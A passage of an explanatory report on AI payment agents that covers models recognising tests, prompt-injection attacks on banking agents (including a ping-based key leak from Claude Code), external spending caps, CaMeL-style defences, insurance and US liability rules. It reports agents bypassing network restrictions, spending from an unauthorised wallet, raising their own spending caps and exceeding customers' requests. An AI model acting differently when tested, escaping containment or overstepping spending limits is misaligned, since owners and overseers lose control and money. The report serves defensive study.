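That is close to a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what models do. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because it seemed to recognise the evaluation.

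Measured rates of test recognition depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, found that frontier models can often recognise tests, but that using different real-use transcripts for comparison could change which model ranked highest. A question that worked well for one model could also give results little better than guessing for another.

Replaying real inputs makes a test harder for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's replays, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations. Tools are harder to imitate, since a realistic test needs plausible balances, receipts and error messages. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to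 the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code and examples of past tool responses.

### What a bank or wallet provider can still learn

Tests are good at comparing models. If two models process the same 2,000 invoices and one fails 40 times while the other fails 10 times, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though both failure rates may differ from those in actual use. The ranking can depend on the number of attempts, as it did in *FinVault*. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled only a few answers per request, but less safe when they sampled 1,000.

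Tests can also catch new errors after an update. If a bank runs 1,000 varied archived payments through each new version, an error that affects 1 payment in 100 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected, while one that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance.

Realistic inputs also help predict whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused failures before. For the types of forbidden content that both methods covered, and whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The selected prompts did so only 54% of the time.

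Test failures can also establish a lower bound on the risk. If an agent fails three times in 10,000 representative tests, its true failure rate is above about 1 in 12,000 with 95% confidence. At 10,000 payments a day, that means at least 0.8 failures a day on average, which may be enough for a bank to keep the agent away from large accounts. The bound still holds if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because it would then fail more often in use than in testing.

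Attack tests work in a similar way. If a wallet provider's own staff can get the agent to pay them in 30% of attempts, a criminal using the same method can expect about the same success rate, and one with a better method will do more damage. The provider can act on that result without knowing how much worse the best attack would be.

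## Limits enforced outside the model

An owner who cannot determine how often an agent fails can still decide how much it can spend. A simple wallet rule, such as the earlier $500 limit on payments, will almost certainly hold. It is much harder to write limits that stop bad payments and still let the agent do its job.

### The model proposes and separate code decides

When limits are enforced outside the model, a tool call is only a request to a separate program, which holds the signing key and the rules where the model cannot reach them. The program looks up the facts it needs, such as the day's spending so far, in records the agent cannot change. It then signs the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

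| Limit | What the code checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and rate limits | The size of the payment, and the total over the last hour or day | Wasteful payments below the limit |
| Approved payees | Whether the payee is on a stored list | A false invoice from a supplier on the list |
| Typed transactions | Whether each field has the right form, unit and range | A well-formed payment of the wrong amount |
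| Position limits | What the account would hold after the trade | A permitted holding that loses value |
| Halt switch | Whether someone has suspended the agent | Losses before anyone uses the switch |

A typed transaction is a form with fixed fields. If the form has no field for an account number, the model must choose a supplier from the company's records, and the code fills in the account. The hidden passage in the earlier invoice example then can't redirect the payment to the attacker, because the model has no field in which to enter the attacker's bank details. The form can also require amounts in whole cents and leave any conversion into a token's units to the code, which prevents the model from converting twice and turning $5 into $5 million. But the code can't use the form to check whether the company owed the $1,200.

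A spending limit can fail when several copies of an agent share a budget. Suppose the limit is $1,000 a day, the agents have spent $900, and two copies each request $100 at the same moment. If the code reads the total for both requests before it records either payment, it approves both and the total reaches $1,100. To prevent this, the code has to handle one request at a time and reserve the money before it signs the payment.

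### The largest loss under a cap

A cap on spending gives a simple upper bound:

maximum loss = cap per period × number of periods before the halt

If an agent can spend $1,000 a day and someone stops it after three days, the owner loses at most $3,000. If 500 agents with the same cap make the same error over the same three days, the owner loses at most $1.5 million. The owner can calculate these limits without knowing how often the agents fail, which model they use or how skilled an attacker is.

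The way a daily cap resets can affect the size of a loss. Suppose a $1,000 cap resets at midnight, the agent starts misspending at 11:59 p.m. on Monday and someone stops it at 12:01 a.m. on Thursday. The error lasts two days and two minutes but spans four calendar days, so the loss can reach $4,000. Applying the same cap to any 24-hour window would limit the loss to $3,000.

A daily spending cap limits the total loss only if someone halts the agent. The time until the halt is usually the hardest part of that limit to guarantee, because someone has to notice the problem first. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its model had spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. Over 91 days, a cap of $1,000 a day allows a loss of $91,000. An owner can avoid relying on quick detection by putting only $3,000 in the wallet and checking the payments before each refill.

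A provider with many agents can add a shared cap on their spending. If all 500 agents together can spend no more than $50,000 a day, the largest loss over three days falls from $1.5 million to $150,000. However, the shared cap will also stop legitimate payments on an unusually busy day.

A spending cap limits only the money that leaves through the capped account. An agent that sells borrowed shares can lose far more than the sale brought in, because the price it must pay to buy them back has no upper limit. Trading agents therefore need limits on what they hold after each trade as well as on what they spend.

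### The case for distrusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, proposes that designers should assume nothing about how the model will behave. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. A browser may contain any number of bugs, but the operating system still controls which files it can open. The equivalent for agents is a reference monitor, code that checks every requested action against an explicit policy before the action takes effect.

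The paper argues that attackers have repeatedly beaten learned defences, first in image recognition and then in language models. Explicit policies are also safer to tighten. If an owner lowers a wallet's payment limit from $1,000 to $500, the wallet still blocks every payment it blocked before, whereas a retrained model may allow payments it previously refused.

The researchers draw on five established principles of computer security, which carry over to payments quite directly:

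- An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, so one that pays invoices has no need to edit supplier records.
- The agent must be unable to tamper with the rules or the code that enforces them.
- Every request has to pass through the check, with no second route to the money such as a card saved in a browser.
- The system should control where sensitive information can go after the agent has read it.
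- The design should allow for people who approve requests without reading them or set limits too high.

The paper applies these principles to eleven real attacks. In one, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. An attacker's hidden instructions led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. When the computer looked up that address, it sent the keys to the attacker's server. The approval check worked as written, but its developers had left a dangerous command off the list of those needing approval.

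A serious objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way around any containment. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents bypassed their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. The paper's response is that the containment was incomplete, because this service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That is fair, but one can find a missing check after any escape, and this doesn't show that engineers could have found every such gap beforehand. The paper accepts that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Payments are probably an easier case, because the program that signs them can be small and can be the only one with the key.

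### A proof before each trade

An ordinary comparison can enforce a spending cap. For rules that combine several facts, *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using Lean 4, a programming language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks mathematical proofs.

A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades worth more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean and revises the translation until Lean accepts it. When an agent later asks to buy 50,000 Apple shares, another program intercepts the request and looks up the firm's available capital. It then uses Lean to verify that the trade satisfies every stored rule. If the verification succeeds, the order goes to the market. Otherwise the system blocks it.

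If the shares cost $200 each, the order is worth $10 million, so the firm needs at least $100 million of available capital. But "available" in the English rule could mean the capital at the start of the day or whatever is left after earlier trades. If it means the starting capital, a firm with $100 million can make ten trades of $10 million and use up everything. If it means the remaining capital, the tenth trade can be worth at most about $3.9 million, and the ten trades together use about $65 million. Lean would accept either version, because both are logically consistent.

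The order in Rashie's example is also a market order, which executes at whatever price is available. The program has to estimate the order's cost before Lean can check it, so the proof applies only to the estimate, and the actual cost may be higher.

Rashie claims that a firm using the full system would be immune to regulatory violations, but identifies the translation as the system's main weakness. If an attacker led Aristotle to match a forbidden action to a permitted symbol, the kernel would approve the violation with a valid proof. Rashie's remedy is a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols.

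*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a difficulty in translating English rules into enforceable ones. A correct translation must allow exactly what the English rule allows in every situation, but English is ambiguous, so any automated check of the match is itself probabilistic. Using an AI system to write the rules therefore moves some of the uncertainty from individual payments to the rules themselves. This is still an improvement, because people can review a written rule before any money depends on it.

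Rashie does not report a test of the system. The advertised speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon Web Services' tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions, and not from tests of trading rules. Amazon formally proved that in Cedar, a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, regardless of the order in which the software evaluates them. Such a proof is useful when hundreds of rules interact, but it adds little to a single $1,000 cap.

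Rashie suggests starting in "shadow mode", in which Lean checks the agent's actions afterwards and the firm compares the results with human compliance reviews. The comparison would at least measure how often the translated rules differ from what the reviewers think the rules mean.

### Orders that the model cannot calculate

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Steward. It traded US shares and funds for five months, from April to September 2026, in a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. One of its nine language-model agents, the portfolio manager, names a share, the percentage of the portfolio to hold in it and a condition that would show the investment idea was wrong. Code then calculates the order.

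Suppose the portfolio is worth $100,000 and the manager wants to put 20% of it into a share that costs $50, which would buy 400 shares. The order also needs a stop, a price at which the broker automatically sells, in this case $45. The code limits the loss on a trade to 0.5% of the portfolio, or $500, if the price falls to the stop. Each share would lose $5, so the code buys 100 shares instead of 400. This assumes that the broker can sell at $45. If the price drops overnight to $40, the loss is about $1,000, twice the limit.

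Further code blocks any purchase that would make cash negative or raise a single holding above 20% of the portfolio. It also limits each industry sector to 40% and stops all buying after a 3% loss in one day. A language model acting as risk manager sees the plan only after these checks. It can reject or reduce a purchase but can't approve one the code has blocked. In the trading team that Na and colleagues attacked, by contrast, a model made the final decision, and planted text could control it.

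Every quarter, Steward can also propose changes to its own instructions. The proposal form lists the six agents whose instructions may change. The risk manager is not on the list, and the form has no field for the order calculations or the limits, so the system cannot submit a request to relax them.

Between late June and late July, a fund of semiconductor shares fell 24.6% while Steward's portfolio lost 0.3%, in large part because the agents had decided to sell their semiconductor holdings in May. The code that sells everything after a 3% daily loss never triggered.

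To test the rules alone, Feng and colleagues applied them to purchases chosen without a language model, using prices from 2015 to 2026. Across 50 random ways of choosing shares, the rules reduced the median worst fall from 37% to 28%. For a strategy that bought recent winners, the worst fall shrank from 61% to 33%. But in the 2026 semiconductor slump, that strategy lost 46% without the rules and still lost 27% with all of them in force, through purchases that the rules allowed.

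The limits also seem to have cost some profit. The live portfolio gained 5.0%, while a simulation of the agents' recorded decisions gained 12.2% and the US market gained 12.4%. Steward had less money invested than its agents intended, partly because the rules reduced purchases and stops sold shares early. But 180 of its 492 orders also expired or were cancelled, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the limits. Five months in a mostly rising market is weak evidence about returns, but better evidence that language models can run a portfolio for months without being able to edit the code that constrains them.

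### Separating instructions from data

Other designs track where each value came from, so that text from an attacker can't decide where the money goes. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. If an owner asks the agent to pay an invoice, the process would be:

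1. The privileged model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the payee and amount, and sends the payment.
2. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the payee and amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program, labels both values as coming from an untrusted document and keeps track of the label in any later calculation.
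4. Before the payment, a policy written in code examines the labels and either allows or refuses it.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to empty the account, the privileged model never receives it, so it can't add that step to the plan. The attacker can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns. A policy that blocks payments to account numbers taken from untrusted documents would stop this, but it would also block payment of genuine invoices, because their account numbers are labelled untrusted too.

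These refusals are common. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated workplaces. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off. Nikolaou and colleagues found the same completion rate with Claude Haiku 4.5, at 6 of 16 banking tasks. Across all four groups of tasks in their test, CaMeL and their own extension of it both blocked 17 of 97 tasks, even though there were no attacks. Another 22 failed under both systems because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted. A better model would probably reduce these failures.

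Garby and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack needed an action that the original plan would never contain, so separating the two models should generally stop these attacks without any further policy. With CaMeL's policies on, no attack succeeded in the completed runs.

Their own system lets the plan explicitly accept an untrusted value for a particular purpose. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its own policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the owner had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the data could not reveal the fraud because the agent was supposed to follow the file. To catch it, a person or program would have had to notice that the payment request looked suspicious.

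*The Same Zero* (2026) compares several defences on the same banking tasks with a DeepSeek model, using 576 attacked runs for each:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Stronger warnings in the instructions | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The paper's own defence, which includes a check on the target of each call | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| A filter that restricts which tools the agent can use | 0.0% | 25.0% |

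The tool filter stopped every attack, but it left the agent unable to complete three-quarters of its tasks. The paper's own defence would be more useful to most owners, provided the attacks it failed to stop could not take more money than the owners could afford to lose.

Newer designs try to recover the lost tasks by extending trust while the agent works. *ATrust* (2026) reports attack success rates between 0.18% and 4.48% in ten test settings, and in eight of them the agent completed more tasks than one with no defence. But at 4.48%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, so a design like this still needs a spending cap.

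CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to require the owner's confirmation before a payment. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues examines every path through a plan before the agent acts, and rejects plans with steps in the wrong order. In a test based on a computer-security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. Their method records which tools a plan has called but not how much it has spent, so a payment agent would still need a running total of spending.

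### Where certainty ends

Code applies a rule consistently, but the rule may be incomplete. The check in *The Same Zero* looked for the target of a call in fields with names such as "recipient" and "email", but not in "recipients", "cc" or "bcc", which AgentDojo's email tool uses. All three attacks that got past the defence changed a password. A rule about payees doesn't cover passwords, even though someone who knows the new password might be able to take the money later.

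The code that enforces a rule can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that a program could reveal whether a bank balance was above a threshold without CaMeL detecting it. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it because of secret information. If a high balance makes the program skip a change, the variable keeps its old value and gets no label, but anyone who sees that value can work out that the balance is high. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a related weakness is that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible data types and error handling make it hard to guarantee where information can go.

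An update can also remove a rule, which is how Bankr lost its block on Grok's replies. A limit gives little protection if the agent can change it. In the *I-HITL* study, models raised their own spending caps. The owner has to prevent the agent from changing the rules, the running totals or the software that reads them, and test after every update that they still work.

The loss in 2012 at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, shows how badly software can fail without any language model. On 1 August Knight began using new order-routing software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an obsolete function, which was still present on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived there, the old code kept sending orders to the market because it did not record that the customers' orders had already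 been filled.

According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. (Rashie gives $440 million, which was Knight's own early estimate.) Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

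Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to any automatic control that could stop orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, having added an average of roughly $2.5 million every second. A working limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Knight's failure is therefore a warning about trusting deterministic software, but also a strong argument for an independent limit on whatever software places the orders.

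In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, already requires such limits for brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to customers. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's controls must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders with an inappropriate price or size, judged individually or over a short period. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't switch them off.

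The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, before Knight's loss, although Rashie presents it as a response to that loss. The Knight case was the first in which the SEC enforced it. The rule's requirement of exclusive control concerns who operates the controls, so Rashie is wrong to argue that a language model used as a filter would fail this requirement because it might let a bad order through. The more relevant problem is that a model can't be relied on to reject every order above a fixed threshold. Even so, the rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, which is a lower standard than mathematical proof.

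### What US banks have restricted

Some U.S. banks have begun to put tighter limits of this kind on their own agents, according to banking and industry sources cited in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 2026). The text of the report in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, adds that several banks set up internal teams after the Hugging Face attack to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. No bank had been affected by such an incident.

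Some banks now separate agents from critical systems, restrict their credentials and keep test environments apart from everyday operations. One source said that banks also limit how long an agent can run, keep passwords and records out of its reach, and prepare backup plans in case they have to shut it down. A time limit can stop an agent sooner, which lowers the maximum loss. Separate records help investigators because the agent can't alter them. Some of these controls existed before the attack, and banks have since tested or extended them.

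A good reason for the change is that agents can behave in ways nobody detected during testing, as Naresh Raheja, a former employee of the US bank regulator OCC, said in Reuters' *Insider*.

Banks are stricter with customers' agents. In October, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were among the firms blocking outside agents from customer accounts, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Some agents had reportedly tried to do more than customers had asked, though there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Citi lets customers give approved services limited, read-only access to account information, but doesn't let outside agents make transactions. Read-only access is a particularly simple hard limit because it gives a service no way to move money.

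Besides safety, the banks may have a financial motive for restricting customers' agents. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents moved this money to accounts with better rates, the banks might have to pay interest to keep it, and paying 3% would cost them about $47 billion a year. The restrictions on customers' agents are therefore weaker evidence of danger than the restrictions banks place on their own agents. The reports also don't specify any spending caps or time limits, so outsiders can't calculate how much a bank could lose.

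### What the limits leave to judgement

The best argument for training is that it can reduce losses that fall within an agent's limits. A company that pays $2 million in genuine invoices a day needs a daily cap of at least $2 million, which allows a loss of $6 million in three days. If 1% of its spending goes to mistaken payments, it loses $20,000 a day without exceeding the cap. A lower cap would also block genuine invoices. Training that halved the error rate would save $10,000 a day without blocking any of them.

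Engineers can turn some of this judgement into rules. For example, code can compare each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record, which should catch most bills for goods that never arrived. But it can't determine whether the company needed the goods or whether another supplier would have been better. The agent faces many such choices, and the model has to make the ones the owner doesn't want to review.

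The two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' system support this argument, because only a judgement about the file's contents could have stopped them. Steward's results also give it some support. A simulation that mechanically followed its analysts' ratings gained 1.3%, while the portfolio manager's choices gained 12.2% after the system's exits and the risk manager's changes.

The evidence on selling is less clear, and the trial can't settle whether the model or the code was better at it. The shares that Steward's agents chose to sell went on to gain another $19,900 in total, compared with only $700 for those sold by automatic stops, which suggests that the code sold at better times. But over the 20 days after each sale, the shares sold by stops beat the market by 4.06% on average, compared with 0.44% for those the agents chose to sell, which suggests that the agents' timing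 was better.

Better training also reduces the work that hard limits create for human reviewers. If an agent makes 10,000 requests a day and the code holds 1% of them for review, people have 100 to check. If training reduces this to 0.1%, they have ten and can check each more carefully. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences.

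An owner should therefore choose a model based on how well it spends money within the limits. A good record may justify giving the agent more varied work, but the spending cap should still not exceed what the owner can afford to lose.

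## Who bears the losses that remain

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but someone still has to bear the losses below it. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 daily cap pays a false invoice for $800, the payment can't be reversed and the supplier has vanished. The money left the owner's account, so the owner bears the loss unless a contract or law shifts it to the company that sold the agent, a bank or an insurer.

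### The guarantee gap

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "guarantee gap" between what technical safeguards offer and what users need. Safeguards make failures less likely, but a user with money at stake often wants an enforceable promise about the result. Even if an agent handles 99,999 of 100,000 payments correctly, its low failure rate does not compensate the person whose payment went wrong.

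One argument is that people who can't tell how much they might lose will give agents only minor tasks, because the possible loss may far exceed the fee. A cap limits the loss, which solves part of this problem, but it gives the owner no right to repayment.

Other industries have long used financial arrangements to fill similar gaps. A builder's client may require a performance bond, under which an insurer pays if the builder doesn't finish. Online marketplaces often hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which Hua and colleagues propose, combines these ideas for jobs people give to agents.

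Some of the seven authors have a commercial interest in agent payments. Two work at t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, and one works at Virtuals ACP, whose own protocol for agent commerce uses similar escrow. Another works at Google DeepMind, and Google has a separate protocol for agent payments.

### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

If an agent only writes a report, the customer can lose no more than the fee, so holding the fee until the report arrives is enough. A currency trade is riskier, because the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. For such jobs, ARS adds optional cover from an underwriter, a company that takes on a risk in return for a premium.

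In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant and the currency agent sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline, a $2 fee and the test for success.
2. The assistant places the fee in escrow, where neither side can take it until someone has evaluated the job.
3. The currency agent asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and asks the agent's side for $1 in collateral, a deposit that it can lose if the job fails.
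4. Andy pays the premium, and the currency agent locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the job stops unless Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk.
5. The system releases the $10. The currency agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the currency agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the currency agent may forfeit its collateral.

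The underwriter has $9 at risk after the collateral, so at a premium of 20 cents it breaks even when about one job in 45 loses the whole $10.

Hua and colleagues say that ARS turns an agent's uncertain work into a deterministic settlement, but this is true only after someone has decided whether the job succeeded. A bank receipt can prove that the exchange took place, but it can't show that the rate was acceptable unless the agreement defined an acceptable rate. If the evaluator is another language model, its verdict is uncertain too.

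ARS is meant to work alongside existing protocols, which deal mainly with permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, records what the user authorised but does not define escrow, reimbursement or dispute resolution. Luitel (2026) similarly complains in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that Google's tracking does not help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

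### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which an agent had to handle a user's money. Half the sums were below about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Every failure lost the whole sum.

Users estimated the risk from a noisy record of 100 earlier jobs and bought cover if their expected loss was greater than the premium. Providers were 90% likely to post a negligible amount of collateral but only 10% likely to post collateral equal to the whole sum. When a provider refused, half the users went ahead without cover. The underwriter set the premium as

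premium = estimated risk × (sum − collateral) × (1 + loading)

where the loading is a margin for costs, reserves and profit. With no loading and a perfect estimate of the risk, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without cover. With a loading of 100%, they chose it for only 12.6% of jobs, and the reduction shrank to 24%.

The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no loading, $3,419 ahead with a 10% loading, and $9,431 ahead with a 60% loading. Hua and colleagues conclude from the debt that a premium equal to the expected loss, with no loading added, is too low. But by their formulas, an underwriter with no loading and perfect estimates breaks even on average, so the debt was probably bad luck in that run. Their conclusion still holds, because an underwriter that only breaks even on average has no margin to cover unlucky losses.

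The simulation's measure of users' losses leaves out the premiums they pay. Suppose a $1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of failing and the provider posts $200 in collateral. Without cover, the user loses $100 on average. With a loading of 25%, the premium is also $100. The simulation would show the covered user's loss as zero, although the user pays as much on average as before. The certainty that cover provides may well be worth that price.

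Requiring collateral prevented some failures. In the runs that varied the loading, the share of jobs that failed fell by 12% to 23%, because providers refused to post large deposits for risky jobs and some of those jobs never went ahead. The requirement also stopped some jobs that would have succeeded, and none of the study's four measures includes what users lost as a result.

Users' losses fell most when the underwriter was worst at judging risk. When it missed every risky job and raised no false alarms, it estimated the risk at zero and offered free cover. Users then took cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. The simulation counts claims as paid even when the underwriter has no money left, but a real user might recover very little from a bankrupt underwriter.

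### Rare failures and shared failures

A simulated underwriter can estimate a failure rate of 15% from 100 past jobs, because about 15 of them will have failed. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 100 jobs failed. Failures that rare are hard to measure even with far more than 100 tests.

Small errors in the estimate also matter much more when failures are rare. In the simulation, the underwriter's estimate is

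estimated risk = p × (1 − share of failures missed) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the underwriter misses nothing but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The underwriter would then estimate a true risk of 15% as 15.85%, which barely changes the premium. But they would estimate a true risk of 1 in 100,000 as about 1%, making the premium roughly 1,000 times too high. Owners of reliable agents would have no reason to buy cover at that price.

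Insurers usually improve their estimates by collecting claims, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that agents change too quickly for this to work. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, three years of claims would span nine doublings, and the oldest claims would help little in pricing the newest agents. They propose that insurers also use performance tests, repeated as the agents change. That seems sensible for common failures, but insurers would find rare ones as hard to test for as owners do.

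The simulated jobs also fail independently, whereas real agents that share a model may fail together. In the earlier example, the agents of 1,000 companies all fail on the same day, one day in 1,000 on average, and each company loses $5,000. The average loss is $5,000 a day, so an insurer that adds a 20% margin collects $6,000 a day. It needs 834 days of premiums to cover a $5 million loss, and there is a 57% chance that the loss comes sooner. To be sure of paying, the insurer must hold several million dollars from the start or buy cover from another insurer, and it will pass on the cost to its customers.

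According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those caused by failures at a model's provider. Such an exclusion would protect the insurer in the example, but it would leave all 1,000 companies without cover when they needed it. Almost any bad payment by an agent begins with something its model wrote, so a broadly worded exclusion could remove most of the cover.

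Some companies may be insured against losses caused by their agents without knowing it. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in existing policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, which insurers had priced without accounting for agents. Insurers have begun to add exclusions, so a company could lose this protection when its policy comes up for renewal.

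They also believe that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and testing. Several of them work for insurers or brokers, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they would benefit from a larger market. That makes their forecast less persuasive, but it makes their account of the obstacles more persuasive.

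### Whether cover makes owners careless

Compensation moves a loss from one party to another without preventing it. If an attacker takes $5 million and an insurer repays the owner, the attacker still has the money and the insurer is $5 million poorer. Over time, the insurer's other customers pay for the loss through their premiums.

Insurance can increase losses if it makes owners less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a $10,000 control would reduce a company's expected losses by $30,000 a year. An uninsured company has good reason to buy it, but a company with full cover at a fixed premium doesn't, because the insurer would get the whole benefit. If the insurer lowers the premium by $12,000 for customers with the control, the company gains $2,000 by installing it and the insurer gains $18,000.

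An insurer can also refuse cover to a company with no spending cap. There is some historical evidence that insurers can improve safety. Trout and colleagues point out that American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and that insurers' inspectors helped halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and safety practices also improved in those years, so insurers don't account for the whole decline.

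Under ARS, the provider can lose its collateral, which gives it a reason to be careful. The simulation can't show how well this works, because it fixed each job's failure rate in advance and nobody in it became more or less careful after buying cover.

The simulation also did not include fraud. In the currency example, Andy and the currency agent's operator could secretly agree to send the $10 to a friend and report a failure. Andy would recover the $10 and the fee. After losing the 20-cent premium and the $1 deposit, the two of them would make a profit of $8.80. More collateral would make this less profitable, but it would drive away honest providers. Hua and colleagues leave strategic behaviour to later research.

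### Payments the owner authorised but did not want

Without insurance, who bears the loss may depend on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under its definitions, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*).

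The Federal Reserve's parallel text on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, makes an exception for people to whom the consumer has given a card, a code or another means of access to the account. Their transfers fall outside the definition until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer have permission. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies this exception to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, in which case the consumer bears the whole loss.

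If the same rule applies to agents, an owner who gives an agent a debit card and tells it to spend at most $100 bears the loss when it spends $900. But the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could still argue that the owner bears the loss because the agent is only the owner's tool, so the owner initiated the transfer. It could also argue that the owner bears the loss for having given access to the company running the agent, which is a person.

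The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks, too, might unwittingly end up covering agents' mistakes. It treated whether the consumer had authorised an agent's transaction as an open question. Banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, but it is doubtful that this duty applies when the bank carried out exactly the order it received.

The middle column below gives the most natural reading of the regulation. The last column lists questions the text doesn't answer, which a court or regulator would have to settle.

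| What happens | Probable result for a US consumer | Undecided by the text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its instructions | The owner bears the loss | Whether the rule on exceeding authority applies to software |
| An attacker's hidden text makes the agent send money | The owner probably bears the loss | Whether the attacker or the agent "initiated" the transfer |
| An attacker tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then uses it | The transfer is probably unauthorised, which limits the owner's loss | Whether the attacker obtained the card details "from the consumer" |

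An owner who discovers a problem should tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has permission. This can protect the owner from later payments but not from those the agent has already made. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, notice counts once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee has received it.

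Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a company whose agent empties its treasury account has to rely on its contracts with the bank and the agent's provider. An owner who personally holds the keys to a crypto wallet has no bank to ask for a refund.

American credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. An agent that received the card from the cardholder may well have apparent authority, even when it breaks the cardholder's instructions.

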